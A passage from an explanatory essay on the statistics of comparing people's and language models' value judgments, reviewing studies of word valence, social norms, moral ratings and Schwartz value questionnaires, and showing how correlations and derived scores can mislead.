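$$\bar d - 2s \quad \text{and} \quad \bar d + 2s$$

If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them should fall between the limits of agreement. For the two breathing meters, the mean difference was only -2.1 litres a minute, but the limits were -79.7 and 75.5. Bland and Altman judged this unacceptable for clinical use despite the correlation of 0.94. They advised researchers to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, which is a matter of judgment.

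For Model B, every difference is 5, so both limits are 5 and subtracting 5 would restore full agreement. For Model A, the mean difference is 0 because its exaggerations in the two directions cancel out, but the limits are about -43 and 43. These limits describe Model A poorly because its differences grow with the strength of the opinion. Bland and Altman therefore advised plotting each difference against the mean of the two scores, which would show this pattern.

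Finally, one can fit a regression line that predicts the model's scores from people's. Its slope is r times the model's standard deviation divided by people's, and perfect agreement requires a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Model A's exaggeration shows up as a slope of 10, and Model B's shift as an intercept of 5. But Model D's slope of 0.71 wrongly suggests that its opinions are like people's, only a little milder.

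Testing whether the slope differs from 1 and the intercept from 0 can be misleading. R-bloggers' *Concordance Correlation Coefficient* summarizes Lin's argument that the test can reject nearly perfect agreement if the points lie very close to their line, and that it is less likely to detect disagreement the more scattered the points are. A noisy model could therefore pass the test even when a more precise model fails it.

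| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Matching directions | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Cohen's kappa | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Correlation of strengths | 1 | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| Lin's coefficient | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Mean difference | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Limits of agreement | -42.6 to 42.6 | 5 to 5 | -3.1 to 7.1 | -3.6 to 3.6 |
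| Regression slope | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Regression intercept | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

### Hours, cups and books in one column

The six invented categories share one scale. Everyday quantities do not, and Cronbach and Gleser already listed the lack of comparable units among the general difficulties of comparing sets of scores. Suppose that people and a model give these ideals:

| Category | People | Model |
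|---|---|---|
| Cups of coffee a week | 2 | 10 |
| Hours of television a day | 3 | 3 |
| Books a year | 10 | 2 |

The correlation is -0.68. If the researcher records television in minutes instead of hours, both respondents' answers change from 3 to 180 and the correlation becomes 0.997. Changing the unit of a whole column does not affect r, but changing it for one category moves a single point far from the others, and that point then largely determines r. Calories have the same effect in any list that also includes cups of coffee.

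Rank correlations also depend on the choice of units. The Spearman correlation of the three ideals moves from -1 to 0.5 when television is measured in minutes instead of hours, because any ranking of three hours of television against two cups of coffee is arbitrary. Bear and colleagues used logarithms to stop calories from dominating. Logarithms reduce the influence of large numbers, but the correlation still depends on the units. It is -0.85 with hours and 0.75 with minutes.

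Dividing a respondent's ideal for a category by the same respondent's average removes the unit. People's ideal for television was 1.63 hours and their average was 3.38 hours, so the ideal was 48% of the average, whether measured in hours or minutes. The logarithm of this ratio works much like the scores of the six categories. It is negative if less is better, positive if more is better, and further from zero the greater the proposed change. But it is undefined when the ideal is zero, as GPT-4's was for 19 categories.

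### Dividing by a small difference

Ratios can also create correlations of their own. In 1897 Karl Pearson, after whom the correlation is named, showed that two ratios with the same divisor tend to correlate even if the original measurements have nothing to do with each other. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* illustrates this with three bones of the human skeleton. If one groups measurements of the three bones completely at random and divides two of them by the third, the two ratios will probably have a correlation approaching 0.5. For unrelated measurements x and y and a shared divisor z, Pearson's approximation is

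$$r \approx \frac{V_z^2}{\sqrt{(V_x^2 + V_z^2)(V_y^2 + V_z^2)}}$$

where V is a measurement's standard deviation divided by its mean. If all three vary equally in this sense, the result is one half.

A study of values would have this problem if it divided people's and a model's ideals by the same official statistic for each category. The pull score, (A - S) / (A - I), instead divides by each respondent's own gap between the average and the ideal, so people and the model do not share a single divisor. The problem may partly remain if both have small gaps in the same categories.

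The greater danger is that this gap can be close to zero, which a bone's length never is. Take a respondent whose ideal is 9 and whose sample is 9.5, and vary only the average:

| Average | A - S | A - I | Pull score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 9.2 | -0.3 | 0.2 | -1.5 |
| 9.1 | -0.4 | 0.1 | -4.0 |
| 9.0 | -0.5 | 0.0 | none |
| 8.9 | -0.6 | -0.1 | 6.0 |
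| 8.5 | -1.0 | -0.5 | 2.0 |

Lowering the average by 0.2, from 9.1 to 8.9, moves the score from -4 to 6. With an ideal of 2 and a sample of 6, lowering the average by 1, from 10 to 9, would only move the score from 0.50 to 0.43. Categories with extreme scores therefore tend to reveal the least about values, because the respondent wants almost no change in them.

One extreme score can determine a correlation. Suppose that people and a model have identical pull scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in five categories, so that r is 1. If we add a sixth category in which people score 0.3 and the model scores -9, which was GPT-4's score for sleep at temperature zero, r drops to 0.04. Extreme scores can also create a correlation. If the model's first five scores are in the reverse order, and people score -6 and the model -9 in the sixth category, r is 0.996.

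Using ranks reduces the distortion in both examples, giving Spearman correlations of 0.75 and -0.14, but it can't fix the problem with the score itself. In the table above, the pull score jumps from the lowest value to the highest as the average passes the ideal, so a trivial change in one answer can move a category from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

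## Studies that find high correlations: words, social norms and moral judgments

When people and a model rate every item on one fixed scale, such as 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive), mixed units and small gaps between averages and ideals are no longer a problem. Researchers have compared people and models this way on words, behavior in public places and moral judgments. Most of the correlations they report for judgments of good and bad are above 0.75, and some are above 0.95.

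### How pleasant a word is

Psychologists who study reading need to know how people perceive the words used in experiments, so they ask volunteers to rate thousands of them. One rating is *valence*, or how pleasant or unpleasant a person finds a word. Valence is the word rating closest to a value judgment, but the two differ, since a person can find the word "cake" very pleasant and still think that people should eat less of it.

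A language model could supply such ratings much faster than people can. In *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to rate how a person feels on reading a German word, on a scale from 1 to 7. The prompt gave three sample words for each end of the scale, including AIDS for 1 and vacation for 7. Six earlier studies had collected valence ratings from people, each for between 880 and 5,695 words. The model's ratings correlated above 0.75 with all six datasets and above 0.8 with most of them. The human datasets correlated with each other above 0.80, so the model matched each group of people almost as well as the groups matched one another.

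Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025), in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, compared four models with people on 11 kinds of rating for 390 English words. One of the models was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, the same generation as the GPT-4 that answered the questions about everyday quantities. The prompt followed the instructions that people had received. It described valence as a measure of "value or worth" and called a word negative if it stands for something considered bad, which is closer to a question about values than the German prompt is. For the three more advanced models, about half of the correlations were above 0.9. Valence was not among the three ratings with the weakest correlations, which were arousal (how calm or excited a word makes a person feel), dominance (how much in control it makes them feel) and humor.

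These correlations were higher than those in an earlier comparison by Trott, which ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8. Trott gave GPT-4 each word once, on its own, while Kello and colleagues gave each word ten times, in shuffled lists of 78, and averaged the ratings. The lists may have helped, because a rater who sees many words can compare them, but the two studies also used different words.

A model might do well because the published human ratings were in its training text. Kello and colleagues found two signs against this. First, the models mostly gave whole and half numbers, even when invited to use decimals, while the published means have more decimal places. Second, the models did worse on ratings that people found ambiguous, which wouldn't be expected if they were looking up the answers. These findings make word-for-word recall unlikely, but they don't rule out some influence from the published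 ratings.

In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026) asked two models from OpenAI and two from Meta for 21 kinds of rating on 695 English words that children learn early, such as "hug", "grandma" and "because". Each model rated every word ten times. Spearman correlations with people were above 0.82 for concreteness in all four models but below 0.45 for arousal. The researchers placed valence in a middle group, which they considered a modest but reliable candidate for replacing human ratings.

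Even where the ranks agreed, the ratings themselves could differ considerably. GPT-4o mini's ratings of how easily an adult can physically interact with a thing had a rank correlation of 0.83 with people's, but the model often stretched or compressed the distances between ratings. For concreteness, people rated "in" and "more" as more concrete than "of" and "because", whereas the models gave all such grammatical words low ratings. The overall correlation stayed high because the models still rated these words as less concrete than words for solid objects.

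The low correlations for arousal are partly due to the human ratings. In the German data, ratings from different human studies also agreed less on arousal than on valence. Conde and colleagues suspected that the concept itself is ambiguous, which would limit how closely a model could match people's ratings.

### Two words added to a prompt

A model may also rate an item based on the wrong meaning. Siew, Chang and Wong (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor*, studied 283 words and phrases from Singapore's colloquial English, such as "suay" (unlucky). Ninety students at the National University of Singapore provided the final valence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o then rated the same items at a temperature of zero.

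They used two prompts. The general prompt asked how reading the "word/multi-word expression" makes a person feel. The specific prompt was the same except that it twice inserted "Singapore English" before that phrase. The table shows how the model's ratings correlated with people's under each prompt, and how the ratings from two halves of the human group correlated with each other:

| Rating | General prompt | Specific prompt | Two halves of the human group |
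|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Concreteness | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Arousal | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Humor | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

The rise from 0.40 to 0.76 can't reflect a difference in values between models, because the model, the words and the human ratings were the same in both cases. Most likely, the correlation rose because the specific prompt made clear which meaning to use. For example, people rated "your head" the funniest item on the list, but without the hint, a model would probably read it as just a part of the body.

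A researcher who tried only the general prompt might have concluded that GPT-4o and Singaporeans feel differently about many things, when the model had often failed to recognize what the things were. The specific prompt narrows the gap, but 0.76 is still well below 0.92. Part of the remaining gap may exist because Siew and colleagues removed 20 people whose answers hardly correlated with everyone else's, which makes the remaining people look more consistent.

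The model's valence ratings were also more spread out than people's. Their standard deviation was 1.55, compared with 1.04 for the human means.

### Laughing at a job interview

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) studied judgments of how appropriate a behavior is in a given situation. They combined 37 behaviors, such as laughing, belching and praying aloud, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and one's own room, to make 555 scenarios. There were also 555 participants, all from the United States, and each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

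The researchers asked GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025 and retired that summer, a different question. They described the survey and asked the model to estimate the average rating that the American respondents would give each scenario, with up to two decimals. They repeated this five times per scenario. The estimates explained 89% of the variation in the human averages, a correlation of about 0.94.

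On average, GPT-4.5's estimates were 0.68 points from the human average. Each of the 555 participants had a larger average distance. Participants could give only whole numbers, so the researchers repeated the comparison after rounding the model's estimates, and the model still did better than 553 of the 555.

Three later models also did better than at least 98% of participants before rounding. GPT-5 had a slightly higher correlation than GPT-4.5, explaining 91% of the variation, but its average error was larger, at 0.81 points. This means it was slightly better at placing the scenarios relative to each other but worse at matching the actual ratings.

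Some of the largest errors look like misunderstandings rather than different norms. People gave reading in church an average of 6.43, and GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture, while the model treated reading as a private activity that might disturb the service. Other errors are harder to explain this way. For example, all four models rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did. Errors correlated positively between every pair of models, at between 0.29 and 0.60, so averaging several models' answers would not remove them all.

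The comparison with individual participants is less impressive than it sounds, because the participants were not trying to predict the average. Suppose five people rate chewing gum in class at 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8. The average is 5, and their ratings differ from it by 2 points on average. A model that answers 5 matches the average exactly, but it need not have any opinion about gum. Similarly, an anthropologist can predict which foods a community considers unclean without sharing that view.

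Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate a behavior's appropriateness are reporting a norm they believe others share, not really a personal preference, so people and the model are estimating the same thing. This is plausible for belching at a job interview but less so for praying aloud in a park, where some raters may know what most people think and disagree. The researchers accept that a future study should give people the same prediction task as the model. People would probably come closer to the average if they were asked to predict it.

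The correlation of 0.94 does not depend on this comparison, and it shows that GPT-4.5 can accurately predict Americans' judgments about manners. But these predictions are closer to a description of average opinion than to an ideal, because correctly predicting that Americans disapprove of something does not show how the model itself would judge it.

### Moral judgments from -4 to 4

The best-known study of moral judgments, *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), asked GPT-3.5 for its own ratings of 464 short scenarios from five published papers. In some scenarios a person shouted at a waiter or took someone else's parking space, and in another a person rescued someone from an oncoming car. The scale ran from -4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.95.

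According to the forum post *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, the prompt consisted of an instruction, some examples and then the new scenario. The examples came from 16 scenarios that the researchers had set aside, and they probably helped the model use the scale as people do.

Dillion and colleagues called their result "just one anecdote". They thought moral scenarios might be unusually easy, because a model can detect an intentional act, some damage and a vulnerable victim from the words alone. GPT-3.5's ratings differed from people's where two loyalties or duties compete. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

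All 464 scenarios came from published papers, so GPT-3.5 might have been trained on them. The researchers checked whether it had memorized them and concluded that it had not. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, then tested this more directly. They took 72 of the old scenarios and wrote 72 new versions, changing details such as the harm done, the vulnerability of the victim or the intention behind the act. A sample of 727 people, representative of the United States in age, gender and ethnicity, provided the human ratings.

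Across all 144 scenarios, the correlations ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. They were 0.97 to 0.98 for the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 for the new ones. Some memorization or a narrower range of good and bad acts among the new scenarios could explain the drop. Either way, the models did well on text they are unlikely to have seen.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) had reached a more negative conclusion by rewording 30 of the old scenarios so that the text stayed similar but the meaning changed. Models and people agreed less about the reworded versions. Dillion and colleagues object that several of them make little sense, such as one in which a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten. The objection is fair for that scenario, but it can't explain disagreement about reworded scenarios that do make sense.

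### Does the correlation hide more extreme ratings?

Grizzard and colleagues (2025) criticized the high correlations for a different reason. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), they collected ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations from 940 people and compared the averages with predictions from GPT-4o and from text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 used in the 2023 study. The predictions correlated highly with the human averages, but the researchers found clear gaps in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

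The criticism is right in principle, because a correlation ignores exaggeration like the imaginary Model A's. The count of 52 is harder to interpret. With 940 raters, the human averages may be so precise that a statistical test detects even small gaps, so the count alone doesn't show how large the gaps are.

Dillion and colleagues (2026) reported that GPT-5's ratings were on average neither higher nor lower than people's, and suggested that newer models may have less systematic bias. This doesn't answer Grizzard and colleagues' objection, because comparing means can't detect a model whose ratings are too extreme at both ends. The exaggerations in the two directions cancel out, as they do with Model A.

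Other figures in the same paper can. GPT-5's mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between its ratings and people's, was 1.00. When two sets of ratings have the same mean, this error depends only on their correlation and their standard deviations, $s_m$ for the model and $s_p$ for people:

$$\text{MSE} = (s_m - s_p)^2 + 2(1 - r)\,s_m s_p$$

If GPT-5's ratings had been as spread out as people's, the first term would be zero, and with r at 0.97, an error of 1.00 would require a standard deviation of about 4.1. On a scale from -4 to 4, the standard deviation can be at most 4, and only if half of the scenarios are rated at each end. Rounding in the published figures could bring the required value slightly below 4, but not low enough for a list that includes mild acts. The spread of GPT-5's ratings must therefore have differed from that of people's. If the standard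 deviation of people's ratings was 2, for example, GPT-5's was either about 2.8 or about 1.1. The formula fits both values, but the results of Grizzard and colleagues for earlier models make the wider spread more likely.

The difference is also larger than the uncertainty in the human ratings. When the researchers repeatedly split their human participants into halves, the halves differed by an average of 0.23 points per scenario. GPT-5's average difference from people was probably around 0.8 points, if its errors were roughly normally distributed.

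Part of this may come from comparing one respondent with an average. If 70% of people rate an act at -4 and 30% rate it at 0, the human average is -2.8. A model that gives the most common answer, -4, looks too harsh even though it agrees with most people. This could also explain some of the wider spread in the Singapore ratings.

So the criticism holds against using a model's ratings in place of people's, but it is much weaker as evidence that models and people disagree about which acts are good or bad. Similarly, GPT-4 and people both wanted less lying and swearing, but only GPT-4 gave zero as the ideal.

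### Why the everyday quantities gave a different result

The next table compares these designs with the two comparisons by Sivaprasad and colleagues. It leaves out the English word studies because their correlations cover many kinds of rating. It includes a second part of the 2026 moral study, in which GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 predicted the average answers in 32 countries to 36 survey questions about family values.

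| Study | Items | What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conde and colleagues | German words, 880 or more per comparison | Valence, 1 to 7 | Above 0.75 |
| Siew and colleagues | 283 Singapore English items | Valence, 1 to 9 | 0.40 or 0.76, depending on the prompt |
| Strimling and colleagues | 555 scenarios | Predicted and actual average appropriateness, 0 to 9 | About 0.94 for GPT-4.5 |
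| Dillion and colleagues, 2023 | 464 scenarios | Morality, -4 to 4 | 0.95 |
| Dillion and colleagues, 2026 | 144 scenarios | Morality, -4 to 4 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| The same, family values | 36 questions | Predicted and actual average answers across all countries | 0.52 and 0.68 |
| Sivaprasad and colleagues, descriptions | At most 46 descriptions | Pull scores from ratings | 0.33 |
| Sivaprasad and colleagues, quantities | 36 quantities | Pull scores from amounts in different units | -0.02 |

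The age of the model does not explain the gap. GPT-3.5 is older than GPT-4 and reached 0.95 on moral scenarios, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 did well on words. The number of items does not explain it either, because using more items makes a correlation more precise but doesn't tend to raise it. With 36 categories, the usual 95% confidence interval around -0.02 runs from about -0.35 to 0.31, and even the upper end is far below the results for words and moral judgments. However, pull scores do not meet the assumptions behind that interval.

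A more important difference is that the pull score removes direction. Suppose people and a model both think less television and more sleep would be better, and all their first numbers lie a third of the way from the average to the ideal. Every pull score is then 0.33, for both television and sleep. On a scale from bad to good, both would rate more television below the neutral point and more sleep above it, and this shared opinion would raise the correlation. Studies of words and moral acts get much of their high correlation from this contrast between good and bad things. Two respondents could share every ideal and still have unrelated pull scores.

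The correlation also depends on which items are rated. The moral scenarios include both rescues and serious harm, and such a mixture can hide a poor ranking of the minor offenses, as it did with Model D's scores. Correlations were lower on the more contested questions about family values, at 0.52 for Llama 3.3 and 0.68 for GPT-4.1. These results are not directly comparable with the moral ratings, because the models and answer scales were different and the models predicted people's answers rather than giving their own. But they suggest that even direct ratings of the everyday quantities might correlate less than the moral ratings do, since people want less of most things on that list.

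A shared scale is probably not enough to produce a high correlation. GPT-4 and people rated the descriptions of teachers, dogs and grandmothers on nearly the same scale, but their pull scores correlated at only 0.33. This suggests that the low correlation comes partly from using a derived score, although the descriptions also differ from the quantities in content.

The Singapore result suggests another possible cause. The television question asked how much "a person" watches in a day, without naming a country or year, while the human answers came from workers on Mechanical Turk. Naming that population in the prompt might change GPT-4's averages and therefore the pull score. It would affect the ideals less, unless the prompt also led the model to predict what those people consider ideal.

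None of these studies varied the scale, the score and the prompt separately for the same items. Researchers could do this for the everyday quantities by asking people and one model to rate, from -4 to 4, how good or bad it would be if people did more of each thing, and by collecting averages, ideals and first numbers from the same respondents. If the direct ratings correlated well and the pull scores did not, the score would probably be the cause of the -0.02 correlation. If the direct ratings also failed to correlate, the claim that GPT-4's values differ from people's would have much better support, provided that people and the model disagreed about whether more of each thing would be good or bad, and not just about how good or bad.

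## Whether a model's ratings express stable values

Even a high correlation between people's and a model's direct ratings of everyday quantities would be weak evidence of shared values if the model's ratings changed with the wording of the question or did not match its choices. Researchers have tested both possibilities, but mostly with questionnaires about general values such as security and tradition, not with questions about television and sleep.

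### One questionnaire, five prompts

Psychologists often measure general values with a questionnaire by Shalom Schwartz, which describes imaginary people, such as one who thinks it important never to annoy anyone. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). To measure how much priority a respondent gives a value, psychologists take the respondent's average rating for the items about that value and subtract their average for all items.

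According to Schwartz's theory, these basic values form a circle in which neighboring values tend to go together and opposite values conflict. For example, someone who cares a lot about independence will probably also want new experiences and care less about conformity. Studies in many countries have found this pattern and broadly similar priorities, with care for close friends and family near the top and power over others near the bottom. A model can therefore resemble people in how it ranks values, in which of its values go together, or in both.

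In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) tested six models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. They used a version of the questionnaire with 57 items and 19 values, and compared the models' answers with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. One prompt contained only the questionnaire. The other four also told the model to answer as someone with a particular name, as someone of a certain age, gender, job and hobby, as a character the model had invented, or as a person who cares about one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". Each model answered each prompt 300 times at a temperature of zero and 300 times at 0.7.

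For many combinations of model and prompt, the Spearman correlation with people's priorities was above 0.8. GPT-4's correlation was very low when the prompt contained only the questionnaire, but its published ranking gives about 0.82 when the prompt named a value. Temperature could also matter. When Gemini Pro answered under people's names, its published rankings give a correlation of about 0.83 at temperature zero but only 0.49 at 0.7. At the higher temperature, caring for people close to oneself fell from third place to thirteenth.

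Rozen and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of values across a model's 300 sets of answers. They then drew the values as points on a map, with strongly correlated values close together, and laid it over a similar map made from people's answers. The table shows the sum of the squared distances between matching points for three of the models at temperature zero. A lower sum means the model's values are arranged more like people's.

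| Prompt | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire only | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| A name | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Age, gender, job and hobby | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| An invented character | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| One value | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

In all three models, the structure of the answers fit people's best when the prompt named a value and worst with the bare questionnaire. Models that ranked values in much the same order as people did not always show the same structure. When Gemini Pro answered under people's names, its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.83 with people's, but the structure of its answers was not much closer to people's than with the bare questionnaire.

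The poor fit of the bare questionnaire is hard to interpret because, with this prompt, the models either gave almost the same answers every time or rated items about the same value inconsistently. Only the inconsistent ratings are a sign of incoherence. A person with firm values who filled in the questionnaire 300 times would also give nearly identical answers, and these would not produce a circle because correlations need variation. Rozen and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that one cannot treat these models as individuals with a coherent set of priorities.

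Naming a value in the prompt worked well because the other ratings shifted with it. The named value got the highest ratings, its neighbors on the circle got fairly high ones, and the values on the opposite side got the lowest. The prompt mentioned only one value, so the model had to fill in the rest from what it had learned about how people's values go together. The ratings show that the model has a good knowledge of people's values, but the prompt determined which priorities it reported.

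### The same question in other words

Most of those prompts asked the model to play different people, so the changes in its answers are not surprising. A stricter test keeps the question and changes only its wording. Tian (2026), in *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, did this with seven models that anyone can download, ranging from 2 to 80 billion parameters.

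Each model rated "a human" and "an AI system" from 1 to 7 on eight attributes, in separate prompts. Tian used four wordings in English and four in Chinese, and sent each prompt five or eight times, which produced 6,784 responses. Of these, 13.7% contained no usable rating. Nearly all of these unusable responses reached the limit of 12 tokens (words or parts of words), often before the model had given a number, and some were refusals. No people took part, so the study can't show whether the models rate humans and AI systems as people would.

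On average, the models rated the human about half a point higher than the AI system, but the difference depended on the attribute. In the table, a positive number means the AI system got the higher rating. The last column comes from a later test in which the models rated both in a single prompt, along with a dog, a calculator, a corporation and a professional in the relevant field.

| Attribute | Rated separately | Rated together |
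|---|---|---|
| Productive | +0.68 | +1.31 |
| Reliable | +0.24 | -0.27 |
| Good at making decisions | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| Trustworthy | +0.03 | -1.67 |
| Morally sound | -0.12 | -3.04 |
| Emotionally perceptive | -1.11 | -3.70 |
| Creative | -1.81 | -0.31 |
| Intrinsically valuable | -2.08 | -2.63 |

For separate ratings, only the human's lead in creativity and intrinsic value held up in Tian's main checks. These included analyzing each language on its own, counting related models as one and filling in missing ratings in different ways. The AI system's lead in productivity was clear only in English. The human's lead in emotional perceptiveness was 2.6 points in English and absent in Chinese, perhaps partly because the Chinese phrase puts more stress on consideration for others. The difference in moral soundness was tiny, and its direction changed with the wording. For decisions, reliability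 and trustworthiness, Tian could not establish whether the human or the AI system was rated higher.

Even the lead in creativity depended on the prompt. It shrank from 1.8 points to 0.3 when the models rated everything together. In separate Chinese prompts, it shrank from 1.7 to 0.2 when Tian wrote "a person" instead of "humans". The Chinese word for "humans" can also mean humankind, which has produced far more than any one person, so the new wording may have changed what the model was rating rather than its opinion. The two words added to the prompt about Singapore English probably had a similar effect.

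Little of this change was due to chance. When Tian calculated the differences separately from the odd-numbered and even-numbered repeats, the two sets correlated at 0.98. The correlation was only 0.53 on average between wordings, and 0.56 between the two languages. The two columns of the table correlate at 0.49. Repeating one prompt ten times, as in the study of GPT-4 and everyday quantities, therefore misses most of the important variation, which comes from changes in wording and language.

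This instability also limits how well such scores could correlate with people's. If two wordings measure the same thing with independent errors and correlate at 0.53, a score from one wording should correlate with anything else at no more than the square root of 0.53, or about 0.73. Averaging four wordings would raise the limit to about 0.90. The limit for plain ratings is probably higher, since a difference between two ratings contains the errors of both.

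Other studies of stability have had mixed results, according to *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of research that applies psychological tests to models. One study found that models expressed consistent values when researchers paraphrased or translated the questions, although less so on controversial topics. Others found that small changes to the prompt or to the order of the options changed the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models tended to pick whichever option had the label "A". After the researchers corrected for this, the answers to political questions were no better than random.

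### Comparing ratings with choices

A model could give stable ratings and still not act on them. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing But Not Doing*, using 3,000 requests for advice posted on Reddit about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each request, GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each of the ten values in an older version of Schwartz's theory. The researchers divided these 20 actions into five multiple-choice questions with four options each, which made 15,000 questions in total.

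Ten models, five American and five Chinese, answered the multiple-choice questions and a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. Forty-seven Americans who had passed the attention checks did the same, but each answered only about 107 of the multiple-choice questions. Every respondent then had two profiles of ten numbers, one for each value. The first profile showed how highly they rated each value in the questionnaire, and the second showed how often they chose the actions written for that value.

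The correlation between ratings and decisions was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for people. Both figures are very uncertain because each is based on only ten values. The 95% confidence interval around 0.32 runs from about -0.39 to 0.79, so the small difference is little evidence that models and people differ.

The models' decisions hardly differed from one another, however. Every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00 between their decision profiles. This may seem to contradict the 0.32, but agreement between two models involves only their decisions, and the 0.32 also depends on their ratings. Suppose that two imaginary models both have these scores:

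| Value | Rating | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 2 | 0 |
| Benevolence | 1 | 2 |
| Tradition | 0 | -2 |
| Security | -1 | 1 |
| Power | -2 | -1 |

The two models' ratings have a correlation of 1 with each other, and so do their decisions. But within each model, ratings and decisions correlate at only 0.3, so something other than the ratings must lead both models to the same decisions.

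The quality of the advice could be the reason. In one example, a mother complains that her former partner wants to take their three-year-old son to his new girlfriend's house without consulting her. The options are to insist on being consulted about all such plans, to propose a meeting about their earlier agreement, to focus on the fun the boy will have, or to remind the father of their family traditions. Most advisers would probably propose the meeting, whatever they think of tradition or pleasure. If the actions written for some values tend to be better advice, sensible respondents will choose those actions more often, however they rated the values. This would also explain why the average decisions of people and models correlated at 0.99. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation. A simple test would be to ask other people to rate how sensible each action is.

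The near-perfect correlations also depend on how the researchers calculated them. A profile contains only totals, so two models can choose differently in many questions and still have the same profile. The totals are also more precise for models, because each value was an option in about 6,000 of the questions a model answered but in only about 43 of a person's. The random error in a person's profile is therefore about 12 times as large. People's decision profiles varied widely, and some pairs of people had strong negative correlations, but part of that variation is noise, since people gave the same answer only 69% of the time when they saw a question again.

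When Huang and colleagues told four of the models to choose the action that best fit a named value, the models were right 88.7% of the time. This makes it less likely that the link between ratings and decisions is weak because models can't tell which action expresses which value. Unstable ratings are also a less likely explanation. Ratings varied more than decisions across five versions of the prompt (about 9% compared with 2.5%), but the questionnaire profiles in English and Chinese correlated at 0.95 or higher for every model. That is far above the correlation of 0.56 between languages in Tian's study, perhaps because these models were generally larger, the translation was an established one and the profiles did not depend on the difference between two ratings.

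The word "doing" in the study's title also overstates what the study tests. A model that picks an option from a list is still answering a question, so the study compares two kinds of answers and doesn't test whether a model's actions match what it says.

### Does a human questionnaire measure the same thing in a model?

Ratings may also fail to predict choices because the questionnaire does not measure a model's values. Psychologists call this a problem of *construct equivalence* and know it from research across cultures, where a test developed in one country may measure something else in another. Ye and colleagues argue in their review that researchers need to test whether the concept of values carries over from people to models.

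In several studies, models' ratings did not seem to express stable values. Their answers to values questionnaires did not fit Schwartz's structure, some models agreed with both a statement and its reverse, and some gave mostly high or mostly low ratings regardless of the item. Subtracting a respondent's average rating corrects for a tendency to rate high or low, but not for agreement with contradictory statements.

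Rozen and colleagues found the circle after naming a value in the prompt, but the model was playing many different people, so the result does not settle whether its ratings express stable values. The review also cites work by Han and colleagues, who found that models use partly different internal mechanisms to express values learned in training and values requested in a prompt. A human-like structure in role-played answers may therefore reveal little about the answers a model gives without a role.

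If Schwartz's categories don't suit models, researchers could look for better ones in the text models generate. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*. They adapted an old idea from psychology, that a language develops words for the important differences between people, so researchers can find those differences by studying its vocabulary.

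The researchers used one language model to extract statements that express values from large collections of text written by models, and another to name the value behind each statement. Merging near-duplicates reduced the 1,183 values to 123. The researchers then asked 33 models for advice on 123 questions, one for each value, under 21 instructions. This gave 693 combinations of model and instruction, which they treated like 693 people. Another model scored the answers for all 123 values, and a statistical analysis grouped values whose scores rose and fell together.

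The result was five groups: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality were generally positively correlated with each other, and all three were negatively correlated with risk-taking. This resembles the conflict in Schwartz's theory between openness to change and attachment to the existing order. The individual values, such as equity, adventure, order, achievement and logic, are also familiar.

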